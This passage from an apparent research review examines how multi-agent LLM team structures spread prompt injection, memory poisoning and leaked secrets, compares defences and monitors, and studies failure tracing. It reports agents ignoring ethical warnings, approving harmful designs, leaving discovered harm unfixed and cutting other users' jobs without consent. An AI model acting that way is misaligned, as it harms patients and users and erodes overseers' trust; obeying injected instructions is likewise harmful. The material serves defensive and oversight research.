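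They also attacked two widely used applications, one for research and one for financial trading, and succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios. The three failures suggest what can stop an instruction. In two, the planted text ended up in a saved file that no agent read again. In the third, the trading system turned its input into a table of numbers, which left almost no room for an instruction. A link that carries only numbers would still pass on the false 38 percent figure, though.

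### T-Guard's 94.8 percent

Liang and colleagues built a prototype defence, T-Guard, which compares what an outward-facing agent saw with what it wrote. A mismatch lowers trust in that agent and in agents that depend on it. When trust in an agent is low, it can no longer take risky actions, such as changing important files, reading sensitive data or contacting other agents.

T-Guard reportedly blocked 94.8 percent of attacks, but this figure includes attacks that would have failed anyway. In the tests, which used GPT-4o on one framework, about 48 percent of attacks succeeded without a defence and 5.2 percent succeeded with T-Guard. T-Guard therefore stopped about 89 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. With T-Guard on, attacks succeeded least often in the mesh (2.6 percent) and most often in the ring (8.2 percent).

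T-Guard's input screening caught about 94 percent of attacks and raised false alarms on 2.5 to 4.9 percent of harmless inputs. Half of the test runs contained an attack, a far higher share than most teams would face. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, there would be about 36 false alarms for each attack caught. The researchers tested T-Guard only against their own kind of attack.

### Cutting off suspect agents

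Instead of restricting a suspect agent's actions, a defence can stop other agents from reading it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, do this with a graph neural network, a model that learns from both the items in a network and the links between them. After each round of messages, the system takes four steps:

1. It converts each agent's text into a list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}_i$, and the messages from agent j to agent i into another, $\mathbf{e}_{ij}$.
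2. It updates each agent's numbers several times, using those of the agents it reads.
3. It calculates the probability $p_i$ that agent i is compromised.
4. It removes the links that carry a flagged agent's output to others.

Steps 2 and 3 can be written as

$$\mathbf{h}_i \leftarrow \mathrm{COMB}\Bigl(\mathbf{h}_i,\ \mathrm{AGGR}_{j}\,\psi(\mathbf{h}_j,\mathbf{e}_{ij})\Bigr), \qquad p_i = \sigma\bigl(f(\mathbf{h}_i)\bigr).$$

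Here ψ combines a neighbour's numbers with its messages, AGGR pools the results over all the agents that agent i reads, and COMB merges them with agent i's own numbers. The functions f and σ then turn the final numbers into a probability. The method uses the graph because an answer that looks normal by itself may stand out beside what the agent's neighbours wrote. The network learns from labelled records of attacked teams running on GPT-4o-mini.

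In the main tests, eight agents, including three attackers, discussed a question. The table gives the share of agents with wrong answers on a set of commonsense questions.

| Topology | GPT-4o-mini, before discussion | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, G-Safeguard | DeepSeek-V3, no defence | DeepSeek-V3, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 29.1% | 45.9% | 27.5% | 55.2% | 31.3% |
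| Tree | 29.1% | 45.3% | 31.9% | 63.4% | 28.8% |
| Star | 29.1% | 48.8% | 29.1% | 74.4% | 29.1% |
| Random graph | 28.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 76.3% | 32.2% |

The starting 29 percent probably consists mostly of ordinary wrong answers, since it hardly varies with the topology. If so, the attack added about 17 percentage points in the GPT-4o-mini chain, and the defence removed all of them.

In this test, which Wang and colleagues call prompt injection, the researchers told the attackers to argue for a wrong answer. No instruction travelled between the agents, so the test was closer to a debate with liars. In a second test, which fits the term better, the attackers passed on an instruction hidden in a tool's output, and the researchers measured the share of agents that misbehaved. With GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 3 or 4 percent to 37 percent in the chain, 48 in the tree, 40 in the star and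 26 in the random graph. G-Safeguard held it at 3 to 4 percent in all four structures. Without a defence, the random graph did best in this second test, although it had done worst when attackers argued for a wrong answer.

When the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, more of them followed the hidden instruction with the G-Safeguard defence than without it, in all four topologies. In the star, 25 percent of agents followed it with the defence and 17 percent without. One possible reason is that G-Safeguard's detector was trained on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents.

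Team size was less of a problem. A detector trained on eight-agent teams worked without retraining in teams of 20 to 80. After three rounds, 0 to 12 percent of agents in these larger teams were misled, compared with 23 to 51 percent without the detector.

G-Safeguard can act only after some agents are already compromised. That is too late to protect a secret an agent has already sent, though an agent can still correct a wrong answer in the next round. Cutting links also does more harm in some teams than in others. In these tests every agent had the whole question, so it could continue without another agent's messages. Cutting off A2 in the water pipeline would leave A3 with no section to work from, and cutting off the hub of a star would end most communication.

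### How well does the detector hold up?

*BlindGuard* (2025), one of two later defence papers that retested G-Safeguard, checked whether it could detect a kind of attack missing from its training. Scores are AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen compromised agent as more suspicious than a sound one, where 50 percent is guessing. On attacks that plant false text in an agent's memory, G-Safeguard scored 94 to 96 percent when trained on such attacks, but 60 to 64 percent when trained only on prompt injection. BlindGuard, which learns without examples of real attacks, scored 73 to 79 percent.

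In *SAIGuard*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared defences against four kinds of attack and averaged the results over the same four topologies. Attacks succeeded 34.6 percent of the time without a defence, 17.4 percent with G-Safeguard and 5.4 percent with SAIGuard. SAIGuard estimates how a message would affect the team before delivering it. If the estimate looks abnormal, it blocks the message or has the sender rewrite it, without cutting the links between agents. Much of its lead over G-Safeguard comes from memory attacks, which succeeded 39.7 percent of the time against G-Safeguard and 3.4 percent against SAIGuard.

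In both comparisons, the defence that did best was built by the same researchers who designed the comparison. The results are also weak evidence about current models, since most runs used GPT-4o-mini and the newest model was DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers tested only the four original kinds of graph, none of which is a blackboard.

### The same links carry secrets

The links that bring an instruction to an agent can also carry private information away from it. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) measured this in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, using 485 tasks from business, finance, healthcare and law. They started with a pair of agents and a piece of protected information, then formed larger teams by adding agents that weren't permitted to receive it. Their main measure was how often the information reached at least one of the added agents.

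With Qwen3-32B on the LangGraph framework, seven-agent stars leaked in 34 to 39 percent of tasks, peer-to-peer teams in 43 to 48 percent, and seven-agent hierarchies in 50 to 52 percent. The ranges cover runs with and without an adversary, which made only a small difference. Team size also mattered little, since peer-to-peer teams of 4, 7 and 10 agents all leaked in about 45 percent of tasks.

In every structure, including the original pair, between 61 and 63 percent of tasks had at least one unauthorised disclosure. The structure therefore affected who received the information much more than whether it leaked.

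This order doesn't hold for all teams. With the same model on AutoGen, peer-to-peer teams leaked the most, in up to 37.5 percent of tasks, and the hierarchy leaked in 24.7 percent. To find out why, Ogundoyin and Ikram looked at how far the added agents were from the agent that first had the information.

| Hierarchy of seven agents | At least one added agent is one step away | All added agents are two or more steps away |
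|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 34.0% | 2.8% |
| LangGraph | 55.9% | 60.3% |

In AutoGen, information travels further only if agents repeat it in their messages, and they often don't. LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read, so a team designed as a hierarchy works partly like a blackboard system. The researchers consider this a likely explanation, but other differences between the frameworks could contribute.

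The choice of model mattered even more. In the larger teams on LangGraph, GPT-5-mini leaked to added agents in 57 to 66 percent of tasks, compared with 9 to 12 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also built a filter, RECONS, that checks whether each recipient is allowed to see the information in a message before delivering it. Without a filter, 96.7 percent of the protected items that should have been hidden stayed readable. RECONS cut this to 29.3 percent, about the same as deleting everything that looks sensitive (28.3 percent). RECONS also kept 94.1 percent of the permitted disclosures, compared with 20.5 percent for blanket deletion. However, the permitted cases came from only 10 scenarios. The filter's detector had missed nearly all the items that still leaked.

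The secrets in this study moved between agents and didn't have to leave the team. But once a secret reaches an agent that can send messages outside the team, an attacker can get it by compromising only that agent.

### Would limiting permissions matter more?

The main objection to focusing on topology is that an injected instruction does little damage if the agents that read it lack the power to carry it out. Under the security principle of least privilege, each program gets only the permissions it needs for its job. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that defences against prompt injection will have to combine this principle with methods for separating instructions from data. Agents today can typically use all their tools, even those the task doesn't require.

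The experiment by Liang and colleagues supports this objection. Their teams summarised web pages and explained code, and neither task requires permission to delete files. Without that permission, an instruction to delete a file would have failed in every topology.

Permissions are also easier to enforce than good judgement, because ordinary software can refuse a forbidden action however persuasive the text is. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a design in which the core of the operating system controls which functions an agent may call. An agent moved into this system but still allowed to call every function behaved almost as before and was no more secure, so any protection has to come from the restrictions. Restrictions can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. McHugh and colleagues report that CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text from controlling an agent's actions,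 solved 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system.

An agent that lacks a permission can ask another agent that has it, so barring A2 from publishing the report achieves little if A2 can get A6 to publish it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore extends least privilege to delegation, so that a subagent gets no more authority than its subtask needs. Even then, A6 would have to check whether a request from A2 falls within A2's authority.

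T-Guard reduced the gap between the most and least vulnerable topologies from 14 percentage points to less than 6, so the choice of topology mattered less once the defence could restrict agents' actions. Because T-Guard also screens inputs, the restrictions may account for only part of the reduction.

Agents can do some kinds of harm without any special permission. The misled agents in the commonsense tests only gave wrong answers, and the secrets in Ogundoyin and Ikram's study moved through ordinary messages. In such cases, the most useful restriction is on who can read whose output, which is part of the team's topology. In the water example, taking away A6's right to publish would stop it from following an instruction to post the report somewhere, but not from leaving out the section on leaks.

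## Why do teams of well-behaved agents let safety problems through?

A team can do harm even when no agent misreads a figure or obeys an attacker. When a manager divides a job into parts, every agent can do its own part well while nobody checks what the parts do together. Psychologists call the human version diffusion of responsibility. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) summarises the classic experiment, in which people were slower and less likely to help in an emergency when more bystanders were present. Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar pattern in teams of Claude models. It accounted for most of the teams' loss of safety on a medical task, but little of the loss on a second task.

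### Warnings that colleagues ignored

Their work builds on *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compared teams with single agents on ten consulting assignments and two programming tasks. In each task, a business aim conflicted with other people's interests. One assignment was to find ways for a regional bank to raise its profits, which the lender Countrywide had once done by discriminating against borrowers. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams served the business aims better than single agents did but scored lower on ethics, which a model graded against the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude.

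Refusals explain part of the gap, because single agents refused more often and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Excluding refusals reduced the gap on the consulting tasks from 2.9 to 2.3 points on a seven-point scale. Human raters scored 74 of the proposals and also found the teams' less ethical.

In the consulting teams, some agents raised ethical concerns by email. Their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to the agents who had sent them. In one programming run, an agent devised a way of recommending news that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced method, but approved the plan without mentioning that the two conflicted. In both cases the message reached an agent that could have acted on it, so the problem wasn't a missing communication link.

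### A budget for fourteen patients

Srinivasan and colleagues studied why this happens. In their experiment, a manager agent and eight coding agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average.

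No program can do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so catching 95 percent means treating at least 27 of them. Even a program that treats nobody else then costs

$$27 \times \$4{,}000 + 73 \times \$500 = \$144{,}500,$$

or $1,445 per patient. A budget of $1,000 per patient pays for only 14 treatments, so a program that keeps to it misses at least half of the sepsis cases. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how far to sacrifice each.

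The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught. The researchers compared the team's score with that of a single agent that used the same model and built the whole program, typically over about 30 runs of each. They made the same comparison for a second program, which chose 50 news articles out of 90. It was supposed to keep misinformation to 5 percent of the list and collect five million views. Its safety score was the share of the list that wasn't misinformation.

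| Model | Points the team lost on sepsis | Points the team lost on news |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's program did, but the same model lost the least on the news task. The models ranked differently again on the consulting task, with a clear gap for Opus 4.1, some gaps for Opus 4.7 and smaller ones for the others. A developer therefore can't use a model's capability, or its results on another task, to predict how it will behave in a team.

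Newer models don't reliably remove the gap either. When Shen, Zhu and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared on consulting and sepsis but stayed the same on news. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 showed large sepsis gaps in the nine-agent team. The two studies organised their programming teams differently, so the result isn't evidence that the later models were worse.

### Failing to look and failing to act

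Agents can fail to take responsibility for the finished program at two stages, discovery and action. A coder that tests only its own module never sees the whole program send sick patients home. An agent that does see this may still leave it alone. It may deflect by naming another agent that should fix the problem, rationalise by arguing that the problem needs no fixing, or ignore the problem and sign off its work.

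To count these behaviours, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript. It recorded whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, whether any discovered harm, and whether any tried to fix it, and it had to support each yes with a quotation. On average across the models, at least one agent discovered harm in 27 percent of the teams' sepsis runs and 7 percent of their news runs. Mythos Preview teams had nine agents that could do each of these things, yet they tested the sepsis program less often than single agents did, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to attempt a fix once they had discovered it. The annotating model had access to how each run had ended, which could have biased its labels.

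A mediation analysis then estimated how much of the safety gap these behaviours account for. The researchers fitted a regression to 1,054 sepsis runs:

$$\text{safety} = \text{team design} + \text{model} + 0.096\,T - 0.176\,D + 0.358\,F.$$

T is 1 if any agent tested the complete program and 0 otherwise. D and F are defined the same way for discovering harm and attempting a fix. Scores are about 28 points higher when agents did all three than when they did none. When agents tested the program and found harm but did not try to fix it, scores are 8 points lower than when they did none of the three, presumably because serious harm is easiest to find in a bad program.

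The gap shrinks when the regression takes the three behaviours into account, as it should if they explain it. Single agents score 24 points higher than teams before the adjustment, 18 after adding T, 17 after adding D and 4 after adding F, so the three together account for 84 percent of the gap. The largest drop comes with F, but that doesn't mean inaction is a bigger problem than failing to look, since an agent can only fix harm that somebody has discovered.

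The 84 percent isn't proof of cause and effect. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the team designs at random, but the agents chose whether to test and fix. A more cautious plan from the manager, for example, could have led to both more testing and a safer program.

On news, the same analysis explains only 16 percent of the gap, and even that could be due to chance. No Mythos Preview team discovered any harm from its recommender, yet these teams came within three points of the single agent. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation for the sepsis results but accounts for at most a small part of the news results.

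### Six reviews and one safety lead

The researchers tried to close the gap by changing how the team communicated and who was responsible for safety. The table gives the average gain over the unchanged team for the designs in the mediation analysis. The middle column is the part of the sepsis gain that testing, discovery and fixing account for.

| Design | Points gained on sepsis | Share explained | Points gained on news |
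|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Designated safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
| Document and lead | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |

Review didn't reliably help. The researchers tried three arrangements, in which each coder had its own reviewer, the coders reviewed one another, or the manager reviewed everyone. They tested each arrangement both with ordinary instructions and with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Reviewers still approved the work one piece at a time, and a program can fail even when each piece meets its author's instructions. Another explanation comes from Shen, Zhu and colleagues' teams, where reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve whatever passed.

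Spreading responsibility didn't stop safety problems from getting through either. In one version, every coder was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and was told to fix any problem it saw, in any module. In another, coders had to report concerns to the manager, which decided what to do. But coders didn't often notice anything to report, and the manager couldn't edit files, so it had to hand any repair back to a coder.

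The safety document was a specification the manager wrote before dividing up the work. It raised the sepsis score without making agents test more or find more harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made coders more cautious within their own modules, for example by treating patients in doubtful cases.

The designated lead was one of the eight coders. It had to make sure the integrated system met the safety goal, and it could change any file to do so. On sepsis, the average gain slightly exceeded the gap, but results ranged from a gain of 79 points with Mythos Preview to a loss of about one point with Opus 4.1. On news, the lead alone made almost no difference.

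Combining the document with the lead was the only change that reliably brought sepsis teams into the range of single agents. Some of those single agents had two extra sentences about safety in their instructions, so mentioning safety doesn't fully explain the gain. On news, the combination recovered about two thirds of the average gap. It also did best on consulting with Opus 4.1, where the lead was an ethics specialist outside the normal chain of command.

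The comparison between one lead and eight responsible coders is the most informative, because agents in both versions were allowed to repair one another's work. When everyone has the same duty, each coder may leave the test to somebody else, as bystanders do. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the lead did better because safety was its main assignment, while the other coders had modules to finish.

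### The manager at the centre of the star

The star topology didn't protect the team, even though its manager was connected to every coder, had read both goals and could open every file. The manager's job was to hand out tasks, and it had divided the program into eight modules, so it had no second version of any module to compare. Adding a safety lead changed only what one coder knew it was responsible for and what it had authority to change.

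Studies of other structures found similar results. Shen, Zhu and colleagues sampled 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents with hierarchical, hub-based, flat or random structures. Structure had little effect on ethics scores, though hierarchies and hubs did slightly worse than the rest. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a flat team of eleven with a hierarchy of twelve. When Opus 4.7 agents were told to put business first, the flat team scored 0.81 points below the single agent on a seven-point scale, and the hierarchy scored 0.95 below. In the four scenarios with complete data, however, the hierarchy did better than the flat team, scoring 0.51 below the single agent compared with 0.68.

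Links may sometimes matter. The group chat let all nine agents read one another's messages, which turned the star into something like a full mesh. With Mythos Preview, it recovered 54 of the 59 points lost on sepsis. With Opus 4.7 it recovered 16 of 36, and with Opus 4.6 it made the result slightly worse. The manager opened each chat with a summary of who was doing what, so the chat also gave every coder a view of the whole project. Mythos Preview may have made better use of that view than the other models did.

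### A standard that one agent sets

All five models in the main experiments come from Anthropic. Shen, Zhu and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models and found no general gap between single agents and teams, but this is weak evidence about OpenAI's models as a group. GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics when it worked alone, so a team could not score much lower, and GPT-5-mini often couldn't send emails in the required format.

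The forced conflict between the goals is a more serious limitation. A team that discharges sepsis patients to stay under $1,000 has met one of its two goals, so a low safety score may reflect a deliberate choice rather than neglect. The score also doesn't penalize excessive caution, since treating all 100 patients would earn full marks even at $4,000 each. With the document and the lead, Mythos Preview teams scored 25 points higher than the single agent, but whether that is an improvement depends on how much the extra treatment is worth.

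On the news task, neither goal could be met even on its own. Only 45 of the 90 articles were free of misinformation, so any full list of 50 contained at least 10 percent misinformation, and the 50 most popular articles had only 4.3 million views in total. A more practical test would use a task in which a careful team could meet both goals, so that the budget could not explain a missed safety goal.

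Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent as the standard because it has all the information and its training was meant to make it behave well. Its compromise between cost and lives isn't necessarily right, but the comparison shows that the same model strikes a different compromise in a team, so safety tests on single agents are an unreliable guide to teams. The researchers also point out that keeping to an assigned task is often sensible, because an agent that changes things outside its task can itself do harm.

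### When each agent serves a different person

The agents in these teams shared one set of goals, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different user but draw on the same resource. It compared teams of these agents, which could message one another, with a single coordinator that served every user. It used newer models, including Claude Opus 5, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-max.

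| Shared resource | Score | Opus 5, one coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Full clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

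In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the team did.

As the number of users sharing the computing budget rose from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent with Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. This looks like the bystander effect, although the larger teams also worked on different scenarios. Low scores were linked even more closely to spending the budget on jobs that never finished.

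A lead helped here too. Claude teams with an extra agent told to rank everyone's jobs by value beat the coordinator at 4 and 8 users, but not at 16. Without a lead, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores than other runs of the same scenario, so the total can hide harm to individual users.

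Many of the clinic failures happened when agents had to act on what they knew. Some patients' details arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 teams failed to book one of these patients in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80 percent of cases. Telling every agent to book a same-day visit, use what other callers had reported and finish the booking before ending the call raised the team's success from 71 to 95 percent, compared with 84 percent for the coordinator. In the sepsis team, giving every coder a general duty of safety had failed. The clinic instructions probably worked because each patient already had one agent to act for them and because the instructions named the exact steps.

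For the group meals and trips, having a lead made almost no difference. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with Opus 5 and let only one lead agent place the order. The team honoured the request 47 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when the cases were rerun without this change. The problem was that the agent placing the order often hadn't seen the request. Across all the models, the request had been sent to that agent in at least 94 percent of runs, but it was in the agent's context when it placed the order in only 47 to 67 percent. When software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, the Opus 5 team honoured the request 73 percent of the time.

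## Which structures let people notice and trace a failure?

No known experiment has compared how well people supervise teams with different topologies, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers have counted failures that raised no warning, tested programs that look for a failure's cause, and watched people check the work of AI agents. In the one study that counted warnings by structure, the structure greatly affected how often teams failed but barely affected how often they failed without raising a warning.

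An overseer has to notice that something is wrong and then find which agent and step caused it. Both take time, and people at the leading AI companies read only a tiny fraction of what their agents produce.

### Failures without a warning

If A2's section on leaks never reaches A3, A3 has nothing to work from, and either A3 or the software will probably report that the section is missing. But if only the last paragraph is missing, A3 can continue without noticing.

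Zhou and colleagues damaged messages between agents and called a task failure silent if the run had neither rejected the damaged message nor stopped. Their records were complete enough to check this for 8,335 failures, about two thirds of those in the main experiment. Of these, 20.7 percent were silent, and the share depended heavily on the kind of damage.

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
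|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence altered | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered in place of the new one | 10.0% |
| Request to the worker lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost entirely, or too late | 0% |

Ordinary software can tell that a message is missing or late, but not that a readable message lacks something.

The flat team was a pipeline with an extra link from the worker to the deciding agent. A far larger share of its failures were silent than in the other structures, but it also failed much less often, so the overall rate of silent failures was nearly the same for every structure.

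| Team | Runs that failed | Share of failures that were silent | Silent failures, share of all runs | Failures with a warning, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 94.6% | 18.6% | 17.6% | 77.0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.7% | 18.1% | 17.1% | 77.6% |
| Flat | 32.1% | 51.6% | 16.6% | 15.5% |

The extra link thus mostly prevented failures that would have raised a warning anyway, such as those from lost or late evidence.

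An overseer would still be better off with the flat team, because its runs without warnings are more likely to be correct. If no successful run produced a warning, about 20 percent of the flat team's runs without warnings were wrong, compared with about three quarters in the other two teams. These shares should be much lower in ordinary use, because every run here contained a planted fault. The 17 percent also depends on how often the researchers planted each fault, since incomplete and altered evidence caused 94.8 percent of the flat team's silent failures.

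A fault can also go unnoticed when the team still completes its task. In a smaller test with incomplete or altered evidence, the flat team completed every task, but an agent had accepted bad evidence in 97.2 percent of the runs. Someone who judged the team by its results would see nothing to repair until a fault affected both paths.

The log of a failed run often contains evidence of the error that no agent used. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read the full logs of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of the runs, some observation or message contradicted the error before the run failed. No agent acted on it in 88 percent of those cases, so about six in ten failed runs contained unused evidence against the error. Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of runs, but none of the responses removed the error.

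The errors also entered early, a median of 18 percent of the way through the run, and the visible symptom typically appeared two thirds of a run later. Someone who checks only at the end has missed most of the time in which they could have caught the error. These figures come from Claude's reading of the runs, although each record had to point to a specific step. Claude also knew the runs had failed, which makes contrary evidence easier to recognise than it would be for someone watching live.

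Disagreement between agents is another clue, but a debate can erase it before an overseer looks, as in the argument over the leaks.

### Does each structure fail in its own way?

If each structure tended to fail in its own way, an overseer would know where to look first. Liu and colleagues tested this in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, using 851 logs with failure labels from the MAST taxonomy. The mix of failure types differed between topologies by far more than chance would explain (χ² = 409.9). The table shows the failure type that Liu and colleagues link to each structure, with an invented example from the water report.

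| Structure | Characteristic failure | Natural logs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Agents withhold or ignore information at a handoff | 256, all from ChatDev | A3 leaves out A2's note that the table was blurred |
| Hub | The hub's checks no longer match the workers' task | 165, all from Magentic | A1 checks that every section is finished, not that its figures are right |
| Peers | Agents wait for one another or abandon their roles | None | A2 and A3 each leave the table to the other |
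| Shared pool | Meaning drifts as agents reuse old entries | 430, all from MetaGPT | "38 percent in the northern district" becomes "38 percent" |

The main weakness, visible in the third column, is that each structure in the natural logs comes from a single system, so the differences between structures could equally be differences between ChatDev, Magentic and MetaGPT. The classification of these systems is also open to dispute, since Huang and colleagues class MetaGPT as a pipeline. Because a log can have several failure labels, the statistical test looks more decisive than it is.

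Liu and colleagues built all four topologies in one framework, LangGraph, to hold the system constant, and they report that the same patterns appear there. However, they planted faults in most of those 408 runs, so the failures partly reflect those faults. The four patterns are reasonable first guesses for someone reading a log, but the evidence that topology causes them is weak.

The researchers then used these patterns to build a diagnostic tool, MAScope. It works out the topology from the log, then gives a language model that topology, how often each failure type occurs under it, and a short description of what usually goes wrong. The model then predicts which of the 14 MAST failure types are present.

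Their score, Macro-F1, combines the share of a judge's reports that are right with the share of real failures it finds, then averages the result over the 14 types. A perfect judge scores 1.

| Judge | Log only | With the true topology and its failure patterns |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-mini, main collection | 0.173 | 0.350 |
| gpt-5.4, main collection | 0.372 | 0.399 |
| gpt-mini, planted faults in other systems | 0.304 | 0.321 |
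| gpt-5.4, planted faults in other systems | 0.320 | 0.356 |

These scores are weak. A judge that found 40 percent of the failures of each type, and was wrong in 60 percent of its reports, would score 0.40. The average gives rare types as much weight as common ones, so performance on common failures may be better, but such a diagnosis is still no more than a hint.

The small model's score may also have doubled with little understanding of structure, because its prompt included failure rates from an earlier release of the same collection. Those rates showed which failures those systems usually have. On runs from other systems, the gain shrank from 0.177 to 0.017. A conventional classifier trained on the main collection had a worse version of this problem, scoring 0.490 on systems it had seen and 0.226 on a new one.

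MAScope's first stage bears more directly on oversight, because tracing an error requires knowing who read what. It identified the topology correctly in 93.8 percent of the natural logs. When all the logs came from LangGraph, so that the system's style could not reveal the topology, it correctly identified 89.2 percent of hubs and 87.3 percent of pipelines but only 56.9 percent of shared pools. One likely reason is that a message names its recipient, while an agent can read a shared pool without leaving an entry in the log. Operators of shared-pool teams would benefit from recording reads as well as writes.

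### Finding the agent and the step

Knowing the type of a failure doesn't identify the agent that caused it. The standard benchmark for identifying that agent is Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs. In each run, people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

The best current results come from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which links each step in a log to the earlier steps whose content it uses. It lists suspicious steps, traces them back to their sources and forward to their effects, and searches for the correction that would have turned failure into success.

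In one example, which closely resembles A2's misread digit, a team had to count the films that appeared in both of two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved the right table, but a second agent misread it and listed *Wonder Woman 1984* in place of *Demon Slayer*. The final count was done correctly, but on the wrong list, so the team answered five instead of six. DeFA traced the error to the step where the second agent misread the table, which matches the human label.

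With GLM-5.2, DeFA identified the right agent in 72.3 percent of runs and the exact step in 52.7 percent. Without DeFA, the same model given the whole log identified the right agent in 62.5 percent and the exact step in 17.9 percent.

A near miss could be enough for a person who only needs a place to start reading, and by that standard the gap between DeFA and the simple method almost closes. DeFA came within three steps of the labeled step in 71.7 percent of runs, and the simple method did so in 68.5 percent. But this standard is easy to meet, because more than two thirds of the runs come from teams whose logs have a median length of ten steps, and a window of three steps on either side can cover most of such a log.

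Planted errors are much easier to find. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point, then inserting an error. On 300 of these, Deng and colleagues found the exact step 80.3 percent of the time, compared with 69.7 percent for the simple method. Planted errors may stand out from the surrounding text, but their labels are also more certain because the researchers know what they inserted.

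The human labels on the original benchmark are less certain. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that a run may contain other poor steps besides the one marked as decisive. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore lets a failure have several defensible causes. When Wang and colleagues looked for the step where the error first entered, they placed it before the labelled step in 37 of 88 runs. Both the labelled step and the earlier one can be reasonable answers to which step caused the failure, because the two definitions differ.

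Some labels leave out the failure that ended the run. In 26 of the 58 runs by teams with an orchestrator, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Wang and colleagues found this with a text search, so the finding doesn't depend on a model's judgement. In 21 of these runs, the benchmark's label attributes the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator. That agent may well have made an earlier mistake, but an overseer who relied on the label wouldn't learn that the orchestrator had been stopped.

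Deng and colleagues' scores combine all the teams in each benchmark, so we can't tell from them whether failures are easier to trace in a pipeline than in a mesh. The number of routes between two agents gives some indication. In the water pipeline, text can get from A2 to A6 by only one route, through A3, A4 and A5. In a full mesh of six agents, it can take any of 26 routes of three steps or fewer, including those that pass through the same agent twice.

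That matters less if the overseer only wants to know who first wrote "38 percent", because searching a dated group chat finds it at once. But a search for that number would miss A4's claim that new mains would save 3.8 million litres a day. Explaining why A4 made that claim in a group chat requires working out which of several messages it relied on, while in a pipeline there is only one candidate.

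### An alarm during the run

Who&When starts from a run already known to have failed, so it doesn't help with silent failures, and it comes too late if the team has already acted on the error. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to monitor runs in progress. After each step, the model is given only the run so far and either lets the team continue or raises an alarm that names an agent and a step.

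Each failed run supplied two training examples, one ending at the decisive error and the other ending one step earlier. The model was trained to raise an alarm only for the first. Further training rewarded it for naming the right step and agent.

On held-out runs, AgentForesight scored 66.4 on a measure that combines missed errors and wrongly placed alarms, compared with 46.6 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the general models tested. The difference in false alarms is larger and matters more to a busy overseer. AgentForesight raised an alarm in 2.4 percent of runs without errors, compared with 43.2 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

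At these rates, if 50 of a team's 1,000 runs contained a decisive error, AgentForesight would flag the right step in about 30 of them and interrupt 23 sound runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would flag the right step in 27 but interrupt 410 sound runs, so many that people would soon stop reading its alarms.

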